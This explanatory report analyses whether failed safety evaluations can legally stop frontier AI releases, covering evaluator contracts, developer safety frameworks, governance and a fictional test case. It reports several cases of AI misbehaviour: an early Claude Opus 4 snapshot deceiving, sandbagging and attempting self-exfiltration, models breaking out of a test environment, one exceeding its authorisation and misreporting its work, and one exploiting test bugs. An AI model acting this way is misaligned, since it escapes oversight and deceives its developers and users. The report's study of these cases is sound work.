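# Can a Failed Safety Evaluation Legally Stop the Release of a Frontier AI Model?

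## What turns a failed safety test into a blocked release

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability so far. Before releasing one, the developer usually tests it for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards, and often lets outsiders test it too. These tests are called evaluations. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), the results inform the decision to release a model but do not determine it.

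In most places, a failed evaluation cannot stop a release by itself. The evaluator only advises whoever makes the decision, usually the developer. The European Commission can restrict a model under the EU AI Act, and in June 2026 the US government used export controls to cut off access to a model developed by Anthropic. In both cases an official gives the order, and an evaluator can at most supply the grounds for it. Members of Congress have proposed bills that would go further.

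### What an evaluation produces

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines evaluation as any activity that measures or analyses the properties of an AI system or of the organisation that runs it. It uses "verification" only for checking whether a specific claim is true, and "audit" for a systematic examination of a company's records, technology and claims, often against a standard.

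Most evaluation results are numbers with caveats. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published with the model to describe its tests and safeguards, is typical. One table gives the share of hostile prompts that the model refused, with error bars. In another test, an automated attacker gets a fixed number of attempts, and the model succeeds only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. A 97% refusal rate counts as a pass or a fail only once somebody has set the rate that a model must reach.

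An adverse finding needs both a measurement and a stated standard that the model, its safeguards or its developer's procedures fail to meet. Brundage and colleagues would take the standard from the company's own policies, from regulation or from industry best practice. A developer who disputes a finding can challenge either the measurement or the standard.

### Kinds of adverse finding

A finding of dangerous capability means that a model can do something harmful at a level the developer set in advance as a threshold. Such a finding seldom stops a release, because developers tend to treat it as a reason to add safeguards. In September 2026 OpenAI concluded that GPT-6 Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its safety framework, the company's published rules on which risks it tests for and what it does when a model crosses a threshold. With the right tools, the model could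 find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released it the same month with stronger protections. The company had applied similar reasoning to biological and chemical risk two months earlier, in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards after testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices seeking biological weapons.

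If the case for release rests on safeguards, a finding that they fail directly undermines that case. But safeguards nearly always fail to some degree. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the government body that tests AI models, wrote in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it had found vulnerabilities in every system it had tested. If one successful attack counted as a failure, none of those systems would have passed. For a finding to carry weight, the evaluator has to report how much time and skill the attack took, how useful the model's answers were, and which defences were switched on. The choice of defences is open to dispute. OpenAI, for instance, ran its published tests of jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) on the bare model, without the additional filters that protect the live product.

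Unsafe behaviour is a separate problem, in which the model does something that no user asked for. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it would withhold a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra. According to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model fell short on staying within its authorisation and on telling users what work it had done. On the same day UK AISI published a study of GPT-6 Astra, which had been on the market for more than three weeks. Khaleej Times' *OpenAI cancels release of newest model due to safety concerns* (2026) reported that in simulations GPT-6 Astra spontaneously carried out cyberattacks at significantly higher rates than two earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI's own tests, however, had shown it respecting security boundaries better than its predecessor. The two sets of tests differed,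 so both results may be right. On 29 September OpenAI added a section to the system card on a new line of always-on agents that run on GPT-6 Astra.

Some findings concern the company more than the model, such as when a developer skips a test it promised in its safety framework or fails to monitor activity it says it covers. Outsiders can rarely discover these failures by prompting a model; they need access to records, staff and internal systems. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week visit to Anthropic in March 2026 by one employee of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR found that changing a single setting relabelled the traffic of Anthropic's internal AI agents, which caused it to bypass the monitoring system. Whether a gap like that breaches a safety framework depends on what the developer promised, and many promises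 are loosely worded. The paper quotes several developers' frameworks that provide for outside evaluation only "as appropriate" or when feasible.

Finally, an evaluator may have to report that it could not reach a conclusion, often because it had too little access. After OpenAI models broke out of a test environment in summer 2026 and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download, METR and the research group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating, but they could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. The model's behavior can also make a measurement unreliable. METR (2026) tried to estimate the length of software task that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time, but the model kept exploiting bugs in the test environment. The estimate was 11.3 hours if those attempts counted as failures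 and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes, and METR considered neither figure robust. METR still judged, partly from scores that OpenAI had shared, that the model fell short of the company's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. Because a report can contain both an inconclusive test and a reassuring overall opinion, readers should check which of the two the developer is quoting.

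### Who tests, and at what stage

Internal teams see the most, but they work for the company that wants to launch. Outside organisations such as METR work by invitation under individually negotiated contracts, and Brundage and colleagues observe that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. METR disclosed in its GPT-5.6 Sol report that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR says OpenAI's review did not lead it to change any conclusions, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

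Government institutes have more standing, though not necessarily more power. The main one in the United States is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the Commerce Department that tests models under voluntary agreements with developers (Hatheway 2026, *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*). In its *Incident Report*, UK AISI describes its job as evaluating models and bringing potential risks to light before they reach the public. Bills in Congress would add independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that the government licenses to assess developers.

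Release also happens in stages. Deployment, meaning any step that makes a model available for use, normally begins inside the company. A limited preview for selected customers may follow, then general access through an app or an API (an interface that lets other software send requests to the model). Some developers also publish the model's weights, its numerical parameters, for anyone to download. A finding may apply to one stage and not the next. OpenAI, for example, required GPT-6 Astra to pass certain alignment tests before staff could use it internally, and it paused internal work that did not comply with its new safeguards. The models that compromised Hugging Face were still in testing, so a ban on public release would not have prevented that incident.

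Publishing weights is the one step that nobody can undo. A developer can patch, restrict or switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot force people who have downloaded the weights to install a fix. Those people can also retrain the model to strip out its refusals. Bengio and colleagues explain that hosting sites can take down their own copies, which deters casual misusers, but a determined person can find the files elsewhere or may already have them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) therefore calls for tests of worst-case misuse, including deliberate retraining for harm, before a developer releases a model. An order that arrives a week after launch may still prevent most of the harm from a hosted model, but it will probably achieve very little if the weights have been published.

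### Three questions to ask of any finding

It matters who made an adverse finding, who has the authority to decide what to do about it, and who can enforce that decision. These are often three different parties, as some cases from 2026 illustrate.

| Case | Who made the finding | Who decided | Force behind the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring gaps at Anthropic, March | METR | Anthropic | None from outside; Anthropic fixed one bug within a day |
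| Jailbreak of Anthropic's Fable 5, June | Another company | US government | Export control directive; users lost access until the government lifted it |
| GPT-6 Astra's behaviour in simulations, September | UK AISI | OpenAI | None from outside; the model stayed available |
| GPT-6.1 Astra's behaviour in testing, September | OpenAI's own testers | OpenAI | The company's own release standard; OpenAI withheld the model |

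The quality of the evidence does not predict the outcome very well. The finding that led to a model becoming unavailable worldwide came from a company with no official testing role, while a model studied by a government institute stayed on sale. Advice can still be effective. Anthropic moved quickly even though it had no known obligation to METR to fix anything. But advice cannot settle the matter when the developer disagrees. Charnock and colleagues note that METR's public report on the Anthropic visit describes no formal route for escalating a problem that the company declined to fix.

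A failed safety test can legally block a release only if a person or agency can enforce, through penalties or a court, a binding duty not to release the model, or to limit or withdraw it. Such a duty can come from a few sources.

- **A contract.** A developer could promise an evaluator or a customer that it will not launch with a serious finding unresolved, and the other side could sue if it did. METR's agreement with OpenAI is a reminder that the restrictions may fall on the evaluator instead.
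- **A company rule.** A safety framework or a board resolution can forbid a launch. The people who enforce it work for the company or sit on its board, and the company can usually amend it.
- **A statute or an official order.** A legislature can prohibit a release directly or let an agency do so. The developer can normally ask a court to examine whether the agency acted lawfully, a process that lawyers call judicial review.
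- **A court order.** A judge can forbid a release and punish disobedience, but somebody first has to bring a case and show a legal right to the order.

### Approval before release, or intervention afterwards

A government that wants the final say over a model's release can either require a regulator's approval first or let developers release models until someone orders them to stop. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes both options, the first as a licence to deploy and the second as a supervisory authority that finds and punishes breaches of safety standards.

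*Certified Safe* (2024) argues for what it calls approval regulation, under which a company may not market a product until a regulator has explicitly approved it on the strength of safety experiments. The United States regulates aircraft and medicines this way. In 1937, more than 100 people died after a drug company tested a liquid antibiotic for flavour, appearance and fragrance but not for toxicity. Congress responded in 1938 by requiring evidence of safety before medicines could be sold. It gave the Food and Drug Administration only 60 days to refuse a drug, and extended this to 180 days in 1962. Any approval system needs a deadline default, which is a rule for what happens when time runs out. If silence counts as approval, a slow regulator will approve products it has not finished examining.

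Whether release requires approval matters most when the evidence is unclear. If it does, the developer has to persuade the regulator, so an inconclusive test keeps the model off the market. Without that requirement, the developer can release the model despite an inconclusive test. To stop the release, an official has to learn of the finding, have legal grounds to act, and act in time.

Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, wants the United States to require approval for the most powerful models, arguing that developers can abandon voluntary testing whenever they like. Sexton acknowledges two drawbacks: developers ship new models every few months while drug regulators can take years, and a president could misuse a power over releases for reasons unrelated to safety. *Certified Safe* itself lists a more basic objection among the main challenges: nobody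 yet has a complete list of requirements for a safe model, or reliable experiments to show that a model meets each one. Bengio and colleagues add that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. A regulator with a veto would therefore have to rely on the same imperfect tests that developers and evaluators already argue about. This seems a strong reason for caution about a simple pass-or-fail gate. It seems a somewhat weaker one against the "release gate" in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), where a regulator that is not satisfied could require more tests, stronger safeguards or further training.

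### A fictional case

In an invented example, an American developer called Dunmore AI plans to launch a frontier model, Dunmore 4, in the United States, the European Union and Britain on the same day. Customers will use it through an app and an API, and Dunmore does not plan to publish the weights. It has hired an outside evaluator, Pell Research, to test the safeguards.

Fourteen days before the launch, Pell reports that the safeguards fail against requests for help with biological weapons. Its testers repeatedly obtained detailed assistance, using a method they think a patient amateur could copy. Pell concludes that the model does not meet the standard in Dunmore's safety framework and should not be released as planned.

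Dunmore disagrees. Its staff say that Pell tested a version without the filters that will screen live traffic, and that the answers contain little that a biology student could not find in a library. Pell replies that it asked for the complete system and never received it, and that several of the answers corrected mistakes that would have stopped a beginner. Both sides have a reasonable argument, and a fair retest might take longer than two weeks. For now, Dunmore may decide how to respond to Pell's finding, and it has kept the launch date.

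## Checking the contract between evaluator and developer

The evaluator's contract is the first place to look for someone who holds an adverse finding, but it will probably not help. The agreements that developers and evaluators have described in public cover what the evaluator may see and publish, and nobody has described one that lets an evaluator veto a release. Most of these contracts are private, so such a term may exist, but an evaluator that had negotiated one would have good reason to mention it.

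### What the agreements usually provide

The developer decides how much an evaluator sees, and for how long. According to Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), outside evaluators often get limited access to the model, limited information and little time, which can make their tests less rigorous. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models calls for "appropriate" access but does not define the term.

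Evaluators' access varies widely in practice. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR worked with the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and could read their raw chains of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers. By contrast, the Hugging Face investigation at OpenAI took three times as long as planned, and a more complete set of transcripts arrived only on the last visit.

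In return for access, the evaluator promises secrecy. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved may know which developer they are working with, and they refer to an unreleased model by a codename. Developers have some reason to worry about leaks. According to METR's *Updates* page, METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. An evaluator bound to secrecy cannot report an adverse finding to a regulator, or ask another evaluator for a second opinion, unless the contract or the law allows it.

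Evaluators and developers argue most about publication. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* describes a contract that bars an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Its sources said that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October 2026, and that Anthropic had softened its position by 8 October. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, although it reserves the right to approve reports by evaluators it has not worked with before. OpenAI said that it redacts confidential information but does not ask to approve the full text.

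METR's pilot agreements for the *Frontier Risk Report* gave the four companies no right to approve the public report, whereas some earlier contracts had required METR to submit reports for approval. But any company could leave the pilot partway through, for any reason, and METR would not announce its departure. A developer that disliked the direction of the work could have left to keep its non-public information out of the report.

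Payment follows no single pattern. METR lives on donations, while other evaluators work for a fee.

### Claude Opus 4: advice not to deploy

In May 2025 the public learned that Apollo Research, an outside group that studies deception by AI models, had advised Anthropic not to deploy an early version of Claude Opus 4, and that Anthropic had then released a later version. The main source is the system card that Anthropic published with the model.

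Anthropic had contracted with Apollo to test an early snapshot, a copy of the model saved partway through development, for its ability and inclination to commit sabotage. Apollo used invented scenarios in which the model's standing instructions invited it to consider sabotage. It found that the snapshot engaged in strategic deception more than any frontier model it had studied before. When questioned afterwards, the model sometimes persisted in the deception. It forged legal documents, left hidden notes for future copies of itself and tried to write self-propagating worms. It could also underperform on purpose when it learned that a high score would lead to its withdrawal.

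Apollo thought that the sabotage attempts would probably have failed in practice, and that the snapshot was not capable enough to cause a catastrophe while scheming (covertly working against its developers). But the rate of scheming and deception was so high that Apollo wrote, "we advise against deploying this model either internally or externally".

Anthropic largely accepted the observations, which matched its own, but disputed how much they proved. It attributed most of the behaviour to a fault it had not yet fixed in the snapshot, which deferred far too readily to harmful instructions. Most of Apollo's scenarios told the model to pursue a goal "at any cost", and none used instructions like those in an ordinary product. Anthropic also said that artificial details, such as a company called "SocialMedia Co.", made the absolute level of risk hard to judge. It still called the increase over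 its earlier model Claude Sonnet 3.7 highly concerning.

Apollo's tests were not repeated on the released model. Anthropic relied instead on similar scenarios of its own, including some from an automated auditing tool, and concluded that the model behaved roughly like others already in use. The fix was also incomplete. If the model believed it had already begun copying itself off Anthropic's servers, it would generally continue. Anthropic linked this to the same excessive deference and said the behaviour was still largely present at release because it had added specific countermeasures very late in training. It counted on its security measures to prevent a real escape.

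Apollo's advice concerned an earlier version of the model, so it would be unfair to say that Anthropic overrode a failed test of the product it sold. The process was still weak because Apollo found the problem but never checked the repair, and nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that Anthropic had to ask it to. The public also depended on Anthropic's willingness to publish the advice. Fortune (2025) noted that Google and OpenAI had recently been criticized for publishing similar safety documents late or not at all.

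### METR inside Anthropic

By autumn 2026 one evaluator, METR, had much more access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access like that of an employee. Reuters describes the terms in *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. METR can publish its findings about risks, incidents and company practices, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic may require redactions in narrow categories, but METR may dispute a redaction publicly as long as it does not reveal the redacted material.

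Few other evaluators have these rights. Anthropic sorts evaluators into three tiers, and METR is the only one in the top tier. Evaluators in the middle tier see less than METR but can also publish without approval. Those in the bottom tier do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of an Anthropic risk report, is in the bottom tier. An adverse finding on biological weapons, like the one in the Dunmore case, could therefore stay private if the developer withheld permission.

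METR does publish criticism of developers. In May 2026 METR (2026) concluded that part of an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a staff survey it cited was too small and too loosely worded to show much about the overall risk. On 5 November METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report (August 2026)* (2026). It agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on 15 July, sixteen weeks earlier, was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A right to publish does little to stop a release unless the evaluator can use it before launch.

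Neither Anthropic's public description nor the press coverage mentions a right to delay a release, or a formal way to take an unresolved dispute to Anthropic's board or to a regulator. The day before the announcement, METR proposed private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access, but it did not ask for a veto. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside large banks, and conceded that the comparison was imperfect. The most important difference is that a bank examiner reports to an agency that can give the bank orders.

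### How a contract could bind a developer

The simplest binding term is a promise not to release the model until the evaluator has delivered a passing report, but a pass is hard to define. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. A contract requiring a pass on that question would in effect leave the decision to the evaluator's judgement, and few developers would sign it. Such a term is more practical for safeguards, where the parties can agree in advance who will attack the system, for how long, and what sort of answer counts as a failure.

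A more modest term would let the evaluator publish an adverse finding, or send it to a regulator, before launch. The developer could still release the model, but people with more power than the evaluator would know about the problem in time to act. US federal trade secret law already protects an individual who discloses a secret in confidence to a government official solely to report a suspected violation of the law. But a failed safety test doesn't necessarily violate the law, so an evaluator that wants to be able to warn the authorities should get that right written into the contract.

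Other businesses could impose conditions of their own:

- **Customers** could refuse to take a model without a passing report. Each customer controls only its own purchase, but a condition shared by several large ones could make a launch hardly worth the trouble.
- **Cloud providers** run the computers that serve many hosted models, so a right to suspend service would have immediate effect. They also earn money from the model's use, and some of the largest have invested in the developers they serve.
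- **Insurers** could exclude losses from a model that failed an assessment. The developer could still launch, at its own risk.
- **Government buyers** could make a passing report a condition of purchase. That would keep the model out of government offices without affecting anyone else's access.

Public pledges are weaker than any of these. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed in September 2026, leading AI companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) describes the accord as voluntary, and Reuters reported that President Trump called it "morally binding". An evaluator who sued to enforce it would probably lose.

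### Who could sue, and what a court would order

As a rule, only the parties to a contract can enforce it, which excludes members of the public whom a model might harm. American courts make an exception for outsiders whom the parties intended to benefit, and in England a 1999 statute lets an outsider enforce a term if the contract expressly provides for it. Commercial contracts often expressly rule out enforcement by outsiders. If a customer, a charity or a public body is to be able to enforce the promise, the contract should name it, and preferably it should sign too.

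The usual remedy for a broken contract is money to compensate for the loss it caused. If the developer launches in breach of its promise, the evaluator may have lost almost nothing, since it has probably received its fee. A developer that expected to earn billions could pay those damages and continue with the release. The parties could agree in advance on a large payment for breach, but American courts refuse to enforce a sum so far above any likely loss that it amounts to a penalty.

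The evaluator needs an injunction, a court order forbidding the release, within days. American federal courts grant such an order before trial only if the applicant meets the test that the Supreme Court set out in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008). The applicant must show that it is likely to win the case, that it is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order, that the balance of hardship favours it, and that the order would serve the public interest.

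A clear contract meets the first requirement. Irreparable harm is harder to show, because the worst harm from a dangerous model would fall on people other than the evaluator. The evaluator could argue that its own reputation is at stake, and that money is no substitute for the promise because its damages would be tiny. A judge might accept this, especially if the developer was about to publish the weights, since they can't be recalled. The developer would answer that the test was flawed and that delay would cost it a great deal. A federal judge would normally also require the evaluator to post security to cover the developer's losses if the order turns out to be wrong. For a frontier launch, that sum could be more than a small evaluator can raise.

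Courts sometimes halt very large transactions because of a contract. In 2012 Delaware's Court of Chancery barred Martin Marietta, a supplier of building materials, for four months from pursuing a hostile takeover of its rival Vulcan, because it had broken confidentiality agreements between the two companies. Those agreements stated that money would not be a sufficient remedy, and the court relied on that. Not every court gives such a statement the same weight, but including one has no downside. English judges are more willing to enforce a clear promise not to do something than a promise to do something, so "will not release" is more likely to be enforced than "will ensure that the model is safe".

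A customer would find it easier to prove its own loss, but a judge would probably excuse that customer from the purchase rather than stop sales to everyone else.

### A clause for Dunmore and Pell

In the fictional case, the contract bars Pell from disclosing confidential information without Dunmore's consent, but it contains no promise about release. Suppose the two had instead agreed that "Dunmore will not release Dunmore 4 until Pell reports that its safeguards have passed."

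Dunmore's lawyers would find ways round that in an afternoon. They could call the launch a "limited preview", or retrain the model slightly and name it Dunmore 4.1. Dunmore could obtain a pass with strict filters and loosen them a week later, or simply terminate the contract. Pell could abuse the sentence as well, by sitting on its report and demanding a higher fee. A better version needs more words:

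> 1. Neither Dunmore nor any affiliate will give anyone outside the company access to the Model, or publish its weights, until Pell has delivered a Passing Report on the version and safeguards that Dunmore will release.
> 2. "The Model" means Dunmore 4 and any model derived from it, under any name.
> 3. A Passing Report is a written statement that testers without specialist training, working for the hours in Schedule A, did not obtain the assistance it describes.
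> 4. Dunmore will give Pell the complete system at least 30 days before release. If Pell has not reported by then, the expert named in Schedule B will decide within ten days whether the Model meets the Schedule A standard. If the expert decides that it does, that decision counts as a Passing Report.
> 5. Dunmore will not weaken the tested safeguards after release without a new Passing Report.
> 6. Paragraphs 1 to 5 survive termination. The Harrow Trust, a party to this agreement, may enforce them, and nobody may amend them without the Trust's consent.
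> 7. Pell may give an adverse finding to any public authority at once, and may publish it after removing details that would help someone cause harm.
> 8. Damages would not be an adequate remedy for a breach of paragraph 1, and a court may order Dunmore to comply.

This version would have changed the argument over the missing filters, because paragraph 4 requires Dunmore to supply the complete system. Paragraphs 1 and 5 also close the gap in the Claude Opus 4 case, because they require the evaluator to test the version the public will get.

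The clause still has gaps. Dunmore could train a new model from scratch on Dunmore 4's answers and argue that it is not "derived" from Dunmore 4. It could tune its filters to the tests in Schedule A and leave them weak elsewhere. The clause does not cover use inside the company. It provides an expert if Pell is late, but it doesn't let Dunmore appeal a wrong finding, and Dunmore would surely ask for that right before signing. The largest gap is that Dunmore doesn't have to sign. An evaluator rarely has the bargaining power to insist on a clause like this, though a major customer or a lender might.

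### When the developer pays

An evaluator that depends on a developer's fees has a reason to report favorably, because the developer can hire someone else next time. A veto makes this worse, because the developer then needs a passing report and will look for an evaluator likely to give one. Anthropic says its evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally.

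Investors find audits useful even though companies pay their own auditors, but accountants work under licences and settled standards that AI evaluators mostly lack. A contract can partly protect an evaluator's independence by fixing the fee in advance, making it payable whatever the result, and preventing the developer from dismissing the evaluator before the report is finished. Having someone other than the developer pay would be better still. METR takes no money from AI companies and cannot accept donations from employees of frontier developers, although it uses large amounts of free model access from developers. It reported commitments of about $71 million over six months in 2026, so donors can evidently support at least one large evaluator.

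Donations do not remove the pressure, though. METR acknowledged in its *Frontier Risk Report* that its need for good relations with the companies affected its choices, including the silent exit and its reluctance to contest redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. After the Hugging Face investigation, METR and Redwood said that worry about deterring developers from inviting evaluators in again had shaped some of their decisions about the report. The evaluators stood by their conclusions in both cases. Dependence on access probably matters at least as much as dependence on money. A contract can reduce dependence on access by guaranteeing it for several years, but only if the developer agrees.

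### When the evaluator gets sued

An evaluator that reports a failure risks a lawsuit from the developer for breach of confidence, misuse of trade secrets, or false statements that damaged the developer's business. American law protects honest opinions fairly well, most strongly when the author sets out the facts behind them, but redactions can remove those facts. Even a hopeless lawsuit is expensive to defend, so a small evaluator may call a result "inconclusive" when it thinks the model failed. An evaluator that wrongly passes a model might also be sued by people the model harms.

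The contract can limit the developer's claims against the evaluator, or require the developer to cover the evaluator's legal costs, but it cannot take away the rights of third parties. In September 2026 evaluators published a letter of minimum conditions, since signed by more than 200 researchers, that calls for protection from retaliation. Some would go further and give evaluators statutory immunity, which the FRONTIER Act addresses for licensed verifiers. The objection is that evaluators who face no liability may become careless. Protecting only findings that the evaluator made honestly, by a method it can document, would address most of that concern. Pell has no such protection, so it will want to talk to a lawyer before sharing its findings with anyone outside Dunmore.

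## Checking the developer's own release rules and who can overrule them

An evaluator without a contractual veto should look next at the developer's own safety framework. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish conditions for releasing a model. Each company judges whether it has met its own conditions, and an outside evaluator's adverse finding does not bind it. Some boards and committees can overrule management, and one committee at OpenAI has express power to halt a release.

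Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on 8 July, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) version 3.1 on 17 April. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document on how its practices fit Californian and European rules, but said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation (OpenAI, 2026). In August 2026, OpenAI was rewriting the framework, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

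| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| What should stop a release | No fixed test result; a promise to delay in two scenarios | Inadequate safeguards on a model with High or Critical capability | Remaining risk that the company finds unacceptable |
| Who decides | The CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The CEO or a delegate | An unnamed "governance function" |
| Who can overrule them | The board | The board, and its Safety and Security Committee | The framework names nobody |
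| Must it consider outside findings? | Only for some risk reports | No | Only "where appropriate" |
| Who can change the rules | The board, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust | The CEO or a delegate, after internal advice | Unnamed corporate bodies, which review changes |

### Anthropic's conditional promise to delay

Anthropic used to have a simpler rule. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that in the original policy, the company even promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time.

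Anthropic dropped the unconditional commitment in February 2026. It argued that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace and the careful one can no longer do useful safety research. It now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to following those recommendations alone.

The promise to delay now covers two scenarios, both involving a "highly capable" model (roughly, one that could replace Anthropic's researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress). If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will wait until its own protections are at least as good. The promise doesn't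 apply when several developers are close in capability and one of them is careless, which seems the most likely situation. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases.

Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, so a new model does not always get its own. The CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and what it means for deployment. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company, normally learn of the decision afterwards. The report needs their approval only if Anthropic relies heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that its model adds little to the danger from rivals' models.

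Anthropic must obtain an outside review if the report covers a highly capable model and the public version omits information that a safety researcher would need. The Trust can also request a review, and it must approve the reviewer. The reviewer receives the report within a week of the board and the Trust receiving it and has 30 days to comment, so the criticism may arrive after the decision. Anthropic wants reviewers' judgments to carry "significant weight" with the public and its staff, but it has not promised to follow them.

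A change to the policy requires a proposal from the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer, consultation with the Trust and a board vote. Anthropic issued five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Some of the changes tightened the rules, including the one that let the Trust request an outside review. But the company doesn't have to publish a new version until the day it takes effect, so under the policy it could remove a rule that blocks a release and launch the model the same day.

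### OpenAI's advisers and their limits

OpenAI tracks three areas of danger: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. A model reaches "High" if it significantly increases existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" if it opens a new one. At either level, the company must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before release, and at Critical it must also have them during development. The release of GPT-6 Astra showed that even a Critical finding leads to more safeguards rather than a ban.

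OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group examines the tests and the safeguards, then makes a recommendation. The CEO or a delegate appoints its members for one-year terms and makes the final decision. The group cannot block a launch by refusing to decide, because the framework expressly denies it any ability to "filibuster". It can choose to ask for an independent expert's opinion, which it must then consider. OpenAI arranges outside testing only if suitable testers are available and it thinks the release warrants it.

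The framework also lets OpenAI require weaker safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and conclude that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. The duty to announce the change is a useful restraint because most companies would be reluctant to explain why they had lowered their safety standards.

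The group advises on amendments, as it does on releases, and the CEO or a delegate decides. In April 2025 OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, said the company could not rule out that level for Astra. OpenAI released the model less than four weeks later. Its *Safety overview* (2026) still used the Preparedness Framework's Critical threshold on the day of release.

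The people who apply the rules can also change. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

### Google DeepMind's unnamed decision-maker

Google DeepMind sets "Critical Capability Levels", at which a model without extra protection could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. When a model reaches one of these levels, staff write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. The company may release the model only after "the appropriate governance function" agrees.

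Google DeepMind doesn't say who performs that function or who could reverse its decision. In *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, frontierrisk calls the governance section thin and objects that the framework relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability. The criticism seems fair, because an outside evaluator can't tell from the document where to send an adverse finding. The board of Google's parent company, Alphabet, could intervene, as any board could.

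Google DeepMind's framework lets the company count rivals' weaker safeguards in favour of a release, because a new model then adds less to the danger that already exists. But the company also aims to inform government authorities if a model at a critical level poses an "unmitigated and material risk" to public safety. This is an aim rather than a duty, but an evaluator could reasonably ask the company whether it has informed them.

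### The committee that can halt an OpenAI release

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board may reverse a decision. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the committee gained a stronger power than the framework suggests.

A nonprofit controlled OpenAI, and state attorneys general supervise charities. The company therefore needed to satisfy the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, stated that she did not object, subject to conditions. California's, Rob Bonta, signed a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI. The Delaware conditions allow the committee to require extra safeguards and to halt a release even if the company's own risk thresholds would permit it.

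Several other conditions support that power:

- The committee belongs to the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation. Its chair may not sit on the board of the operating company but can attend that board's meetings and see its information.
- The Foundation appoints the operating company's directors and can remove them.
- On safety and security questions, those directors must consider only OpenAI's mission and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
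- The operating company must tell Delaware's attorney general in advance about significant changes to its governance.

This is the closest thing to a veto at any of the three companies, though the committee is not very independent of the business. The conditions required the Foundation to have, within a year, at least two directors who did not also sit on the operating company's board, including the committee's chair. The other directors could serve on both boards.

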